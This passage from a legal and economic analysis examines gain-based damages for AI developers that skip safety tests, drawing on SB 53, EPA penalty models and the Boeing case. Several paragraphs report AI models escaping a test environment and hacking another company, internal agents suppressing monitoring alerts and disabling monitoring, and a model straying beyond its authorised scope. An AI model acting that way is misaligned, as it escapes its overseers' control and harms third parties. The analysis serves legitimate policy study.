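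Whether these awards are called punitive could matter in practice, because Cooter applies his risk-equivalent method to ordinary negligence, which is not usually enough for punitive damages. A legislature that adopted gain-based awards for AI could call them something else and require only a breach of duty. Under existing law, a court that awarded more than the claimant's loss would very probably have to call the excess punitive.

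Cooter wants courts to treat lapses differently from deliberate wrongs. Everybody occasionally misses a stop sign, and he thinks that damages above compensation, or above the risk-equivalent amount, would make people monitor themselves too much. The same distinction could apply inside an AI company. If an engineer accidentally turns off part of a test suite and nobody notices, the company has had a lapse. If its managers decide to release the model without the tests because a competitor is about to launch, the violation is deliberate, and Cooter's argument for heavier damages applies.

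### The running example

The developer in the running example gained $100 million, has a 10 percent chance of paying, and owes $50 million in compensation if it does. The table compares four awards.

| Award | Total payment if liable | Expected payment | Average profit from skipping the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compensation only | $50 million | $5 million | $95 million |
| Gain, not divided by q | $100 million | $10 million | $90 million |
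| Gain divided by q | $1 billion | $100 million | Zero |
| Compensation plus harm-based punitive damages | $10.05 billion | $1.005 billion | Loss of $905 million |

Compensation hardly affects the decision. Taking back the $100 million without dividing it by q is not much better, because the developer keeps the money in nine cases out of ten. If the court divides by q, the total is $1 billion, of which $950 million is punitive, and the developer breaks even on average. Adding 5 percent to the total would give the developer an average loss of $5 million.

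The single-incident version of Weil's formula, N/q, gives a harm-based punitive award of $10 billion, where N is the expected uncollectable harm and q is the probability of liability. The gain-based total divides the developer's gain by the same probability. The expected uncollectable harm is ten times the gain, so the harm-based award is ten times the gain-based total.

Either award deters this omission if the developer believes the 10 percent figure and can pay. The gain-based award of $1 billion is well below the roughly $10 billion that Weil took to be the most any insurance policy would pay, while the harm-based total is slightly above that limit. The gain-based award is therefore more likely to deter the developer by its full amount. But it leaves no margin, since anything that makes the developer expect to pay less than $100 million makes skipping the tests profitable again.

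A limit on punitive damages could easily leave the developer's expected payment below its gain. The gain-based punitive award is 19 times the compensation, and the harm-based one is 200 times. If a court awarded nine times the compensation, the most that the Supreme Court's preference for single-digit multiples would allow, the developer would pay $450 million in punitive damages and $500 million in total. Its expected payment would be $50 million, half of what it gained.

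### What the award leaves a developer free to do

In *Torts and Restitution*, Cooter and Porat examine how gain-based damages affect both how much of an activity people do and how carefully they do it. Under a negligence rule, the injurer takes the right amount of care because carelessness is no longer profitable. But a careful injurer owes nothing for the harm he still causes, so he does too much of the activity.

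For an AI developer, the activity is training and releasing models. Suppose each model still has a two-in-10,000 chance of causing the $10 trillion catastrophe after the developer runs all the required tests. That is $2 billion of expected harm per model, so a developer that trains five models and runs every test creates $10 billion of expected harm and pays nothing for it. Harm-based damages would not change this in a negligence case either, because there is no breach.

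Strict liability would make the developer pay without a breach, but combining it with disgorgement can deter too much. Cooter and Porat change the doctor's test so that it costs 200 and prevents the same harm of 100. Under strict liability with disgorgement, the doctor runs the test anyway, because she would have to give up the money she saved by skipping it. Polinsky and Shavell likewise expect gain-based damages under strict liability to deter many people whose gains far exceed the harm they cause.

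Taking away the gain from omitting a precaution could amount to a ban on frontier AI. Only withholding a model would be certain to remove the remaining risk, so the gain from omitting that precaution is the whole profit from releasing the model. Some people would welcome that, but the rule would apply equally to a model whose benefits far outweighed its risk.

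## The probabilities a gain-based award still needs

Under the gain-based formula, B/q, the developer in the running example owes $1 billion if an incident leads to liability. The formula does not include N, the expected uncollectable harm, so a jury using it does not have to estimate N. The developer would owe the same $1 billion if the catastrophe it risked were ten times larger or ten times more likely.

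A court making a gain-based award still needs probabilities for two purposes. The first is to decide whether skipping the tests was a breach, which usually means comparing their cost with the expected harm they would have prevented. The second is to estimate q, the chance that the developer will end up paying damages for skipping them. A very rough estimate is often enough to decide breach. The award is much more sensitive to q, although courts have more evidence about it.

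### Breach as a threshold

The usual comparison is the Hand formula, which the American judge Learned Hand set out in a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose. Under the formula, a defendant should take a precaution if it costs less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of the loss. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), a paper on responsibility for harm done by AI agents, notes that scholars dispute this definition of negligence, and American juries usually hear only that the defendant had to take reasonable care. But the formula shows how much a court would have to know.

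Running the tests would have cost the developer $100 million, and the catastrophe would cost $10 trillion. The developer should have run the tests if skipping them raised the probability of the catastrophe by more than 1 in 100,000, the ratio of the two costs.

Suppose one expert puts the added risk at 1 in 2,000 and another at 1 in 20,000. The difference matters a great deal for a harm-based award, because N is $5 billion on the first estimate and $500 million on the second. But both estimates are above the threshold, so the experts agree that the developer was in breach, and the gain-based award is the same whichever expert the jury believes.

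Polinsky and Shavell prove a more general version of this for injurers who know in advance what mistakes the court will make. If the court measures the gain exactly and is wrong only about the harm, gain-based and harm-based damages deter the same acts under a negligence rule. A mistake about the harm then matters only if it leads the court to the wrong finding on negligence.

Harm-based damages deter better than gain-based ones when injurers cannot predict courts' mistakes. If a developer thinks a court might wrongly find no breach, it expects to give up less than its gain, unless the court accounts for that chance in q.

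A mistake matters a lot when it puts the case on the wrong side of the line between liability and no liability. If the two experts estimate 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 200,000, the jury's choice between them decides whether the developer owes $1 billion or nothing. Under the strict liability that Weil prefers, the same disagreement would change the amount of a harm-based award but would not reduce it to zero.

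The relevant probability is also only the risk that the tests would have removed, not the total risk from the model. Suppose the model had a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a flaw that would cause the catastrophe, and the tests would have led the developer to find and fix one in ten such flaws. Then the tests would have reduced the probability of catastrophe by 1 in 10,000. A claimant who proves that the model was dangerous, but not that the tests would have caught the problem, has not proved breach.

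The jury still has to consider the size of the catastrophe, because the threshold depends on it. If the catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, the threshold rises to 1 in 10,000, and the developer in the running example is exactly at the threshold. If it would kill everyone, a loss of $80 quadrillion at the value regulators place on a life, the threshold falls to 1 in 800 million. Hardly any expert could testify that a safety test reduces the risk by less than that, so a developer would be in breach for skipping almost any test, even a nearly useless one. Courts generally limit negligence to foreseeable risks, and they would have to decide how small a risk can be and still count.

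The claimant also has to persuade the court to count the risk of catastrophe, because the smaller incident alone would not make skipping the tests a breach. That incident has a 10 percent chance of happening and would cost $50 million, so its expected cost is $5 million, while the tests cost $100 million.

This creates a legal difficulty, because American courts generally hold a negligent defendant liable only for harm from the risks that made the conduct negligent. In a standard classroom example, someone who gives a child a loaded gun is liable if the child shoots a neighbour, but not if the child drops the gun on the neighbour's foot. The claimant in an AI case would have to show that the injury came from the same kind of flaw that risked the catastrophe. In Weil's clinical trial, participants whom the system deceived could probably show this, but someone who received the wrong dose because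 of a unit error probably could not. Weil's elasticity measures how strong this connection is, whereas here the court needs to decide only whether it exists.

### Proving breach without a probability

A claimant may be able to avoid the Hand formula by showing that the developer broke a statute, took fewer precautions than the rest of the industry, or departed from its own published safety rules. As of 2026, each of these arguments is weaker for frontier AI than for something like a factory boiler.

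The obvious statute is the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53. Its main duties apply to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework", a document describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must also publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a new model. But the statute doesn't specify which tests a developer must run, or how safe a model has to be before release.

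The Legislature stated that it intended to create more transparency, and mentioned due care only as something safety would partly depend on. Brookings, a research institute in Washington, therefore seems to go too far in describing the result as "a duty of care that regulators and courts can evaluate".

SB 53 could still help a private claimant indirectly. Only the Attorney General can recover its penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation, but the act preserves rights and remedies under other laws. California courts can presume negligence when a defendant broke a statute meant to prevent the kind of injury the claimant suffered. A claimant could try to use that presumption against a developer that skipped a test its framework required. The presumption would be much harder to use against a developer that failed to publish a summary, because the missing summary probably caused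 no injury.

Other statutes deal with deception. Lily Li, a lawyer, told IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that consumers could use companies' SB 53 disclosures as evidence of unfair or deceptive practices. After OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment in July 2026 and hacked into Hugging Face, another AI company, a coalition of state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office says in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* that the coalition believes the company may have violated consumer protection and data privacy laws.

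California went further and sued in November. Its Attorney General, Rob Bonta, calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, he says, OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). The state alleges a public nuisance and unfair or fraudulent business practices. It wants the court to make OpenAI give up any profits from its allegedly risky practices (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, Associated Press, 2026).

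The state's gain-based claim against OpenAI is not for punitive damages. To prove that OpenAI's safety promises were deceptive, the state must show that the company's conduct did not match them, which doesn't require estimating the chance of catastrophe. But the gain from a misleading promise may differ from the gain from skipping a test, because it depends on whether customers would have stayed away had they known the truth. Taking only the profits would also fail to account for risky practices that never lead to a lawsuit.

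OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. In a negligence case, that would be an appeal to industry practice, which courts do not treat as decisive. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1932 case in which a tugboat had no working radio receiver. Most tugs did not carry one either, but the court still found a breach because a radio was cheap compared with the cargo lost without it. So a developer cannot excuse a skipped test simply by showing that its competitors skipped it too, but a court that rejects this excuse must still compare costs with risks.

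Industry practice proves breach more directly when a developer did less than everyone else. This requires an established practice, and frontier developers have few that are specific enough. The Legislature found that the major companies had already made publishing a safety framework an industry best practice, but that does not establish which tests a careful company runs. Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary standards can carry legal weight, such as the AI Risk Management Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. *Operational Agency* (2026) describes the framework as emphasising the need to map, measure and manage risks throughout an AI system's life. A developer could do all of this and still skip the relevant test. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* suggests that following a future NIST standard could help a developer defend itself against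 a charge of recklessness.

*Operational Agency* proposes that courts ask what a "reasonable AI developer", meaning a prudent expert in the field, would have done. Evidence of breach would include safeguards that break easily or a lack of human oversight. Juries already hear expert evidence of this kind in medical cases. But if experts disagree about whether a safeguard was good enough, their disagreement will probably be about how much risk it removed.

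The strongest evidence against a developer should be that it departed from its own framework. SB 53 requires the developer to follow the framework, and the developer chose the precautions in it, presumably because it thought them worth taking. A court could rely on that judgment instead of making its own.

The first disputes have been less clear-cut. OpenAI's framework requires special safeguards against misaligned behaviour for models with high cybersecurity risk. Fortune (2026) reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused the company of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without them, although the model had reached that level. OpenAI said the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in September the group also accused the company of releasing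 its Astra model without publishing risk assessments it had committed to, including for loss of control.

Developers also write these documents, and SB 53 lets them make changes without anyone's permission. A company that materially modifies its framework must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. If a broken promise could cost $1 billion, companies would have a strong reason to promise less or use vaguer language. The act limits this by listing ten subjects that a framework must cover, including the thresholds at which a model counts as dangerous, but each company sets its own thresholds.

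Punishing a developer for dropping one of its own tests before an accident would also deter companies from dropping tests that turn out to be worthless. A court could avoid this by treating the decision to drop the test as evidence of breach and letting the developer show that the test was not worth its cost. The developer would then have to argue about probabilities, which it knows more about than the claimant does.

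### Estimating the chance of having to pay

None of these routes to breach helps estimate q, which is the product of several probabilities. Suppose half of all such omissions lead to an incident that injures someone, the victims trace half of those incidents to the developer, and they win and collect in 40 percent of the cases they trace. Then q is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 10 percent.

Some defences reduce the last of these figures. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* points out that a developer might argue that a user who got round its safeguards broke the chain of causation. The paper would allow this defence only for sophisticated attacks. If courts allowed it more widely, claimants would win less often, and a gain-based award would have to be larger in the cases they did win.

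Courts would have more evidence for estimating q than for estimating the chance of a catastrophe, because incidents do happen. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face hack.

Even a short record would help. Suppose developers had skipped comparable tests on 40 releases and had paid for an incident after four of them. The best estimate of q would be 10 percent, although standard statistical methods would give a range of about 3 to 24 percent. For the developer in the running example, that range implies a total award between about $420 million and $3.3 billion.

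This is a wide range, but the same 40 releases would provide almost no evidence about whether the risk of catastrophe was above 1 in 100,000. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the risk was lower would take about 300,000 comparable releases without a catastrophe.

In practice, nobody has a record of 40 comparable releases, and models differ. A court needs to know how many claims succeeded, but also how often developers skipped such tests and nothing happened, which usually only the developers know.

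Public reporting of incidents is also patchy. SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. Most of the situations it covers involve death, bodily injury or harm from a catastrophic risk, which the act defines as a risk to more than 50 people or more than $1 billion of property. The Hugging Face hack did not trigger these rules, according to The Next Web, and OpenAI disclosed it voluntarily. OpenAI later called for California to strengthen the law (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*).

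The reports that developers must make are exempt from California's public records law. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will publish anonymised totals each year. The totals might give a court a rough idea of how common serious incidents are, but not of which companies skipped which tests.

Sometimes the developer does not know either. The broadcaster KQED reports that Hugging Face detected the July intrusion and shut it down days before OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own models. The Associated Press reports another example from California's complaint: in October, OpenAI said it had found that agents deployed inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. An incident that nobody notices leads to no liability, so it lowers q without leaving evidence of the effect.

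Even so, the developer's files are likely to be the best source. They may contain risk assessments, logs of earlier incidents and lawyers' forecasts of what a lawsuit would cost. State investigators can ask for such material before suing. The California Attorney General's Office (2026), in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, announced that it had demanded information from OpenAI about the company's incidents. A private claimant normally has to sue before requesting the documents.

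As with Craswell's multiplier, the probability that matters is the one the developer believed beforehand, which puts both sides in an awkward position. To avoid a finding of breach, the developer wants to argue that the tests would have prevented very little. To reduce the award, it wants to argue that an incident was quite likely and that it fully expected to pay. The claimant wants to argue the reverse on both points. Either side could defend both of its positions, because a catastrophe and a smaller incident are different events, but a jury might not be convinced.

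A legislature could make the task easier by setting a default, such as treating q as 10 percent unless the developer proves it was higher. A developer that wanted a smaller award would then have to disclose its records. Some would rather pay the larger award, since the records might encourage other victims to sue.

### How much the award depends on q

The table shows the award in the running example at different values of q, with the gain fixed at $100 million and compensation at $50 million. The last column gives the harm-based punitive award, N/q, where N is $1 billion.

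| q | Total gain-based award | Punitive part | Punitive part as a multiple of compensation | Harm-based punitive award |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $10 billion | $9.95 billion | 199 | $100 billion |
| 5% | $2 billion | $1.95 billion | 39 | $20 billion |
| 10% | $1 billion | $950 million | 19 | $10 billion |
| 25% | $400 million | $350 million | 7 | $4 billion |
| 50% | $200 million | $150 million | 3 | $2 billion |

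If q is 20 percent or more, the punitive part is at most nine times the compensation, which is within the range the Supreme Court prefers. If q is 1 percent, the total award reaches the $10 billion that Weil took to be the most an insurer would cover. So the gain-based award works best where omitted tests often lead to incidents that victims can prove, and it runs into these limits where incidents are rare or easy to hide.

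In the single-incident case, harm-based awards need q too, but they are ten times larger at every value of q, which gives them a margin for error that the gain-based award lacks. If the jury sets q at 10 percent and the true figure is 5 percent, the developer expects to pay $50 million under the gain-based award, for an expected net gain of $50 million. Under the harm-based award, it expects to pay about $500 million, five times its gain.

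The jury can guard against setting the award too low by choosing a probability near the bottom of the plausible range. If it uses 5 percent and the true probability is 10 percent, the developer expects to pay $200 million for a $100 million gain. By Craswell's reasoning, that does no harm unless courts make mistakes about breach, in which case some careful developers will pay the larger award too.

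### Why strict liability needs a different measure

An award based on the gain alone works only because a court has already decided that the developer should have run the tests. In *The Equipoise Effect*, Huang points out that Cooter and Porat, like Hylton, assume a liability test of this kind, which separates desirable acts from undesirable ones. Strict liability has no such test, so the award takes the gain from both kinds of act.

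Suppose again that a model still carries $2 billion of expected harm after the developer has run every required test. The developer would make a $3 billion profit from it and users would benefit by another $4 billion, so releasing it would be worth $5 billion to society on balance. Under strict liability with damages based on harm, the developer would expect to pay $2 billion and would still release the model.

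Gain-based damages would take the whole $3 billion, because the only precaution left is not releasing the model. The developer would then have no reason to release it, whether the expected harm were $2 million or $20 billion, since the damages do not depend on the harm. Polinsky and Shavell were therefore not surprised that courts did not appear to use gain-based damages under strict liability.

Huang's own proposal, which mixes the two measures, would work under strict liability. Suppose a court is equally likely to take the developer's gain or to charge it for the expected harm. Half the time the developer in this example breaks even, and half the time it keeps $1 billion after paying for the harm. On average it is $500 million ahead, so it releases the model, just as it would if it always paid for the harm. If the expected harm were $4 billion, it would lose $500 million on average and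 would not release the model. Courts would have to estimate the harm in fewer cases, but they would still have to estimate it in some.

Another possibility is to apply strict liability to compensation and award punitive damages only where the claimant proves a breach. American law already works roughly like this for defective products, since a manufacturer can owe compensation without fault but punitive damages require worse conduct. Under this rule, an AI developer would compensate anyone its model injured, and would lose its gain only if it had skipped a test it should have run. This avoids the ban on useful models, but a careful developer would again pay nothing for the remaining $2 billion of expected uncollectable harm, and charging for that harm would mean estimating N.

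## Measuring what a developer gained by cutting safety work

The developer in the running example gained $100 million by skipping its tests. A court would have to estimate that gain, and the formula would magnify any error because it divides the gain by q. If q is 10 percent and the court overestimates the gain by $10 million, the developer pays $100 million too much.

### The same release, done carefully

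The developer's gain is measured against its best lawful alternative, but Huang warns in *The Equipoise Effect* that courts do not always use this baseline when they award what they call disgorgement. Some courts ignore part of the defendant's costs, and others take profits that the wrong did not produce.

A developer's gain from skipping safety tests is the difference between its actual profit or loss and what it would have been if the developer had run the tests before release. Accounting profit alone does not measure this. Suppose a developer lost $3 billion in the year it released its model early, but would have lost $3.1 billion if it had run the tests. Skipping them left it $100 million better off, even though it made no profit. A developer that earned $2 billion instead of $1.9 billion by skipping the tests gained the same amount.

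*An Advisory of the Illegal Competitive Advantage (ICA) Economic Benefit (EB) Advisory* (2005), from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) Science Advisory Board, covers both cases. A panel of economists reviewed how the EPA sets penalties, and their basic question is how much the violation increased the firm's profits or reduced its losses.

Some shortcuts for estimating the gain don't work for firms that lose money. *The Best Welfare Point* (Sher 2017) proposes that injurers pay the victim's loss plus half of their added profit. Where that profit is hard to determine, the paper would let a court estimate it from the firm's net profit margin (net profits divided by net sales). A firm with an 8 percent margin might then pay the victim's damages plus 8 percent. A developer that runs at a loss has a negative margin, so the court would have nothing to add. Even for a profitable developer,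 the added amount would depend on how badly the victim was hurt, which has little to do with what the skipped safety tests would have cost.

The best lawful alternative may also be cheaper than the developer's original plan. If the developer could have finished the tests before the launch date by spending $30 million on extra staff and outside evaluators, its gain was at most $30 million, however valuable the early launch was. The Science Advisory Board suggests a similar approach for a company that painted car parts and broke environmental rules to fill an unexpectedly large order from Chrysler. Refusing the order might have cost the company future business, which is hard to value. It is easier to estimate the cost of bringing the plant into compliance for that amount of work.

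A developer's gain from cutting safety work still counts if its competitors did the same, but their conduct can change the size of that gain. When companies told EPA that it should not penalise violations common to a whole industry, the agency replied that each firm had still saved money and that exempting such violations would give industries a reason to collude. An AI developer that delayed a release for safety tests would lose few customers if every rival ran the same tests, but more if rivals released untested models immediately, so it would gain more by skipping the tests in the second case.

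### How the Environmental Protection Agency calculates it

EPA has based penalties on the violator's gain since 1978. Under its policy, a penalty should take away at least the economic benefit of breaking the rules and add a "gravity" component for how serious the violation was.

EPA (2005) separates three kinds of benefit. Avoided costs are those the company never pays, such as the cost of running a water treatment plant during the years it had none. Delayed costs are those the company pays late, so it gains only what it could earn on the money in the meantime. The third kind, "illegal competitive advantage", covers revenue the company could not have earned if it had complied. NEWMOA's *EcBen and BEN Model 2021* (2022), training slides from an association of state environmental agencies, calls the third kind "wrongful profits".

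An AI developer saves far more by skipping safety tests than by delaying them. Suppose the tests would cost $12 million. Ignoring tax, a developer that never runs them saves $12 million. At a discount rate of 10 percent a year, one that runs them three months after release saves only about $280,000. In both cases the developer may also have earned revenue by releasing early, which a court would have to calculate separately.

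EPA estimates the gain from avoided and delayed costs with a computer model called BEN, short for "benefit", which it introduced in 1984. EPA's *Penalty and Financial Models* lists a 2024 version. The model needs only a few inputs, mainly three dates (when the violation began, when the company complied and when it will pay the penalty) and up to three costs (equipment, one-off spending and yearly expenses). BEN adjusts the costs for inflation and tax, converts them to their value on the date the violation began, and subtracts the cost of complying late from the cost of complying on time. It then adds a return on the difference up to the date of payment.

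EPA gives the example of a company that buys $10 million of pollution-control equipment a year late. At an assumed 40 percent tax rate, the deductions for the equipment are worth about $3 million, so its real cost is about $7 million. EPA assumes that waiting a year raises the price by 1.8 percent inflation, but that the company earns 10 percent on the money. Discounted to the date the equipment was due, the delay is worth about 7.5 percent of $7 million, which EPA calculates as $519,767. If the company pays the penalty a year after that date, EPA's BEN model adds 10 percent and the figure becomes $571,744.

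Skipping $12 million of safety tests saves a profitable developer less than $12 million, because the spending would have lowered its taxes. A developer that owes no income tax because it runs at a loss may get no such reduction, at least that year, so skipping the tests would save it closer to the full amount.

Companies and EPA have argued about the return that BEN adds. Some commenters wanted the agency to use the return on safe government debt for the period before payment, because by then the gain is in the past and carries no risk. That argument may make sense for compensating a victim, but EPA's aim is to remove the violator's incentive. The company used the money in its own business, where it expected to earn more. In the equipment example, adding a safe return of 2.6 percent would give a penalty of $533,281, which is worth only $484,801 to the company at the time it decides to wait.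 It would come out $34,966 ahead. (EPA's table gives $48,480, apparently because of a subtraction error.)

A second version of the commenters' method would have produced a negative gain of $147,798, as if the company had lost money by keeping its $10 million for another year. EPA instead uses the company's average cost of capital, which is the return the company has to offer its lenders and shareholders.

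The choice of rate could matter more in an AI case because lawsuits often last for years. A developer that gains $100 million and pays five years later would owe about $114 million at a 2.6 percent annual return, $161 million at 10 percent, or $249 million if its investors expected 20 percent. With q at 10 percent, the total award for the same omission would range from $1.14 billion to $2.49 billion.

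BEN calculates the gain without dividing it by the chance of a penalty, and the Science Advisory Board recommended that EPA look for ways to take that chance into account.

### Disputes over competitive advantage

BEN assumes the company's revenue would have been the same if it had complied. This makes BEN easy to use because EPA does not have to examine the company's sales. But the assumption is wrong for a company that sells a banned pesticide or builds on a wetland it had no right to fill, and usually wrong for an AI developer that releases a model early.

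EPA asked whether it could build a second model for these cases. Most commenters said this was not feasible, and the agency agreed. It still tries to recover the extra gain, but case by case, with expert help and no set formula. Some commenters thought such cases would be rare. EPA disagreed, though it expected them to be less common than cases of delayed or avoided costs.

The Science Advisory Board criticised the idea of competitive advantage. A larger market share is worth nothing to a company unless it brings in more profit, and it is difficult to show that a violation caused the increase. The board preferred to ask whether revenue had changed and, if so, to estimate the company's revenue and costs with and without the violation.

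It also showed that avoided costs can exceed the gain. Suppose a factory saves $2 on each item by not treating its waste, and the lower cost leads it to increase production from 80 items to 100. It avoided $200 in costs, but it would have made only 80 items if it had complied. Its gain was therefore the $160 it saved on those 80 items plus its profit on the other 20. If it earned $1 on each of those, it gained $180. Singh (1993), in *EPA's Narrow Definition of Economic Benefit Vastly Increases Its Economic Benefit Estimate*, had already argued that the agency's definition exaggerated what violators gained.

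An AI developer might make a similar argument if its testing costs rose with use, for example if it had to check every business customer's application before giving access. A developer that skipped the checks would probably sign up more customers than one that ran them. But most testing before release costs the same however many people use the model, and the board found no such error for fixed costs like these.

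The closest parallel to an early AI release is a company that starts operating before it has a permit. In the board's example, a company opens six months too soon in a market where a new business takes a year to reach full sales. Suppose its monthly profit rises by $1 million each month until it reaches $12 million. Over time it earns $72 million more than if it had waited. Only $21 million of this arrives during the six unlawful months, so a court that counted only those months would miss the other $51 million, which comes in the following year while the company is still ahead of where it would have been.

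But the board thought that the longer the supposed effect lasted, the more speculative the estimate became. Courts would probably reject claims that a head start had permanently increased a company's market share. The board advised EPA to use avoided and delayed costs wherever possible, and to estimate the whole change in profit only when those costs were clearly far from the true gain.

This advice suits a regulator with thousands of small cases. It would work badly in a case against a developer that skipped $12 million of tests to launch before a rival, because most of its gain would be revenue.

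### Boeing's savings on simulator training

Prosecutors measured the gain from a safety-related wrong in the Boeing 737 MAX case. Fortune (2025) reports that Boeing did not tell airlines and pilots about MCAS, new software that could push the plane's nose down if a sensor detected a possible stall. After faulty sensor readings, the pilots of two planes could not regain control, and 346 people died in the crashes. If pilots had needed to know about MCAS, they might also have needed training in a full flight simulator, which Boeing wanted to avoid because it would make the plane more expensive for airlines to adopt.

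In the Justice Department's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* of January 2021, prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States but postponed the prosecution. Boeing paid a criminal penalty of $243.6 million, the amount it had estimated simulator training would cost. Michigan Public (2021) reports that the penalty was less than a tenth of the $2.5 billion settlement. Airlines received $1.7 billion for revenue lost while their planes were grounded, and another $500 million went into a fund for the families of those killed.

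The penalty covered the part of the gain that was easiest to prove, because Boeing had already estimated it. It does not seem to have included profit on sales that Boeing would have lost if pilots had needed simulator training. That profit would count as competitive advantage in EPA's terms, and estimating it would mean working out how many orders Boeing might have lost to Airbus.

The harm was much larger than the savings. At the regulators' figure of $10 million per life, the deaths alone come to about $3.5 billion, some 14 times the criminal penalty. Federal law allows a fine of up to twice the gain or twice the loss from a crime, whichever is greater. In June 2024, lawyers for the victims' families used the loss to calculate a fine and asked the Justice Department to seek up to $24.78 billion, about a hundred times the 2021 penalty.

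Prosecutors continued to base the fine on Boeing's gain. After concluding in 2024 that Boeing had broken the agreement, they reached a deal in which it would plead guilty and pay $487.2 million, twice its estimated savings. The New York Times' *Boeing Agrees to Plead Guilty to Felony in Deal With Justice Department* describes this as the maximum allowed by law, which is true only if the calculation starts from the savings. Some relatives planned to ask the judge to reject the deal, according to Fortune (2024). The judge rejected it that December.

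In a securities filing, Boeing (2025) disclosed a new agreement under which prosecutors would drop the case. The total penalty remained $487.2 million, including the $243.6 million Boeing had paid in 2021. American Machinist's *Boeing’s 737 MAX Plea Deal Approved* reports that Boeing also agreed to provide $444.5 million for a new victims' fund and to invest $445 million, and that the court accepted the deal. Doubling the gain therefore changed the fine far less than basing it on the loss would have.

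An AI developer might leave similar evidence. If its managers had compared the cost of another month of testing with the revenue from launching immediately, a court could start from their estimate. Companies that expected this would have a reason not to write the comparison down, but a firm spending billions of dollars on a model will struggle to plan a launch without revenue forecasts.

### Taking part of the gain

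A court that cannot establish the whole gain may still be able to take some of it. In *Kansas v. Nebraska* (2015), Nebraska had used river water that an agreement between the states gave to Kansas. The water was worth more to Nebraska's farmers than to those in Kansas, so Nebraska could have paid for the loss and still profited. The Supreme Court ordered it to pay $3.7 million for Kansas's losses and another $1.8 million from its gains.

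Huang points out that the two sums Nebraska paid, $5.5 million in total, were probably far less than it had gained. The Special Master, whom the Court had appointed to hear the evidence, could only estimate that the gain was probably "more than several multiples" of Kansas's loss. If it was four times the loss, Nebraska gained about $15 million. The Court thought the threat of disgorgement would be enough to stop Nebraska from doing the same again, though it admitted that it could not tell why the Special Master had chosen exactly $1.8 million.

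Suppose a court is sure that an AI developer gained at least $40 million and suspects that the true figure is $100 million. It could follow the Supreme Court's example and take $40 million, but then skipping the tests might still be profitable. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Restitution and Unjust Enrichment*, an influential summary of American law, however, the claimant has to provide a reasonable approximation of the gain, and any remaining uncertainty counts against the wrongdoer. The developer would then have to show why the figure should be below $100 million, using records it already has.

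### What an earlier release is worth

The table shows one way the developer in the running example could have gained $100 million. The tests would have cost $12 million and delayed the release by four weeks. All the figures are invented, and the calculation ignores tax and interest.

| | Early release | Careful release | Gain from skipping the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company revenue in the four weeks | $500 million | $380 million | $120 million |
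| Cost of serving customers in the four weeks | $200 million | $150 million | –$50 million |
| Cost of the tests | None | $12 million | $12 million |
| Later profit from customers won by launching first | $18 million | None | $18 million |
| Total | | | $100 million |

The company took in $500 million during those weeks, but $380 million would have arrived anyway, mostly from customers using its older models. The gain was the remaining $120 million minus the cost of serving the extra customers, or $100 million. If a court mistook the $500 million for the gain and divided it by a q of 10 percent, it would award $5 billion instead of $1 billion.

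A delay may only postpone a developer's sales. If customers sign up four weeks later and stay four weeks longer, the developer loses only the return it could have earned by having the money sooner. On a model that makes $3 billion in profit over its life, four weeks at 10 percent a year comes to about $23 million. But if a newer model will replace it on a fixed date, the developer loses four weeks of sales. The developer would probably argue for the first situation and the claimant for the second. The truth will often be somewhere in between, because rivals do not move their release dates when one company runs more tests.

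OpenAI's delays in 2026 give some idea of the scale of the gain. After the Hugging Face hack, it paused for two weeks the training that prepares its latest models for release, according to Axios in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. In September it shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope during internal tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*).

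Another Axios article that month, *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*, relied on unnamed sources, so its figure is uncertain. If it is right, OpenAI takes in about $5.4 billion every four weeks. Shelving the model cost it less than that, because customers could keep paying for GPT-6 Astra. If GPT-6.1 Astra would have increased revenue by 5 percent, each four-week delay costs about $270 million, minus what OpenAI would have spent serving the extra customers. The 5 percent is a guess, and a court would want the company's own forecasts with and without the new model.

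A training pause does not reduce sales immediately, but it may delay the next release or leave expensive chips idle. The pause costs less if the company can use the chips to serve customers or do other research.

OpenAI chose these delays, so there is no gain to take away, but they could help a court estimate the gain in another case. The Science Advisory Board mentioned the average profits of comparable ventures as one way to estimate what a violator had expected to gain, and a developer that has delayed one release for safety reasons probably has records of what the delay cost. A legislature could also avoid the estimate by tying fines to something easier to observe, such as the cost of the computing used for training.

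### Market position and valuation

The largest figures in lawsuits against AI companies come from their valuations. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the parents of Adam Raine allege that OpenAI shortened testing and rushed the launch of GPT-4o, and they connect the rush with a rise in the company's value from $86 billion to $300 billion. OpenAI denied responsibility for Adam's death in its November 2025 answer to the complaint.

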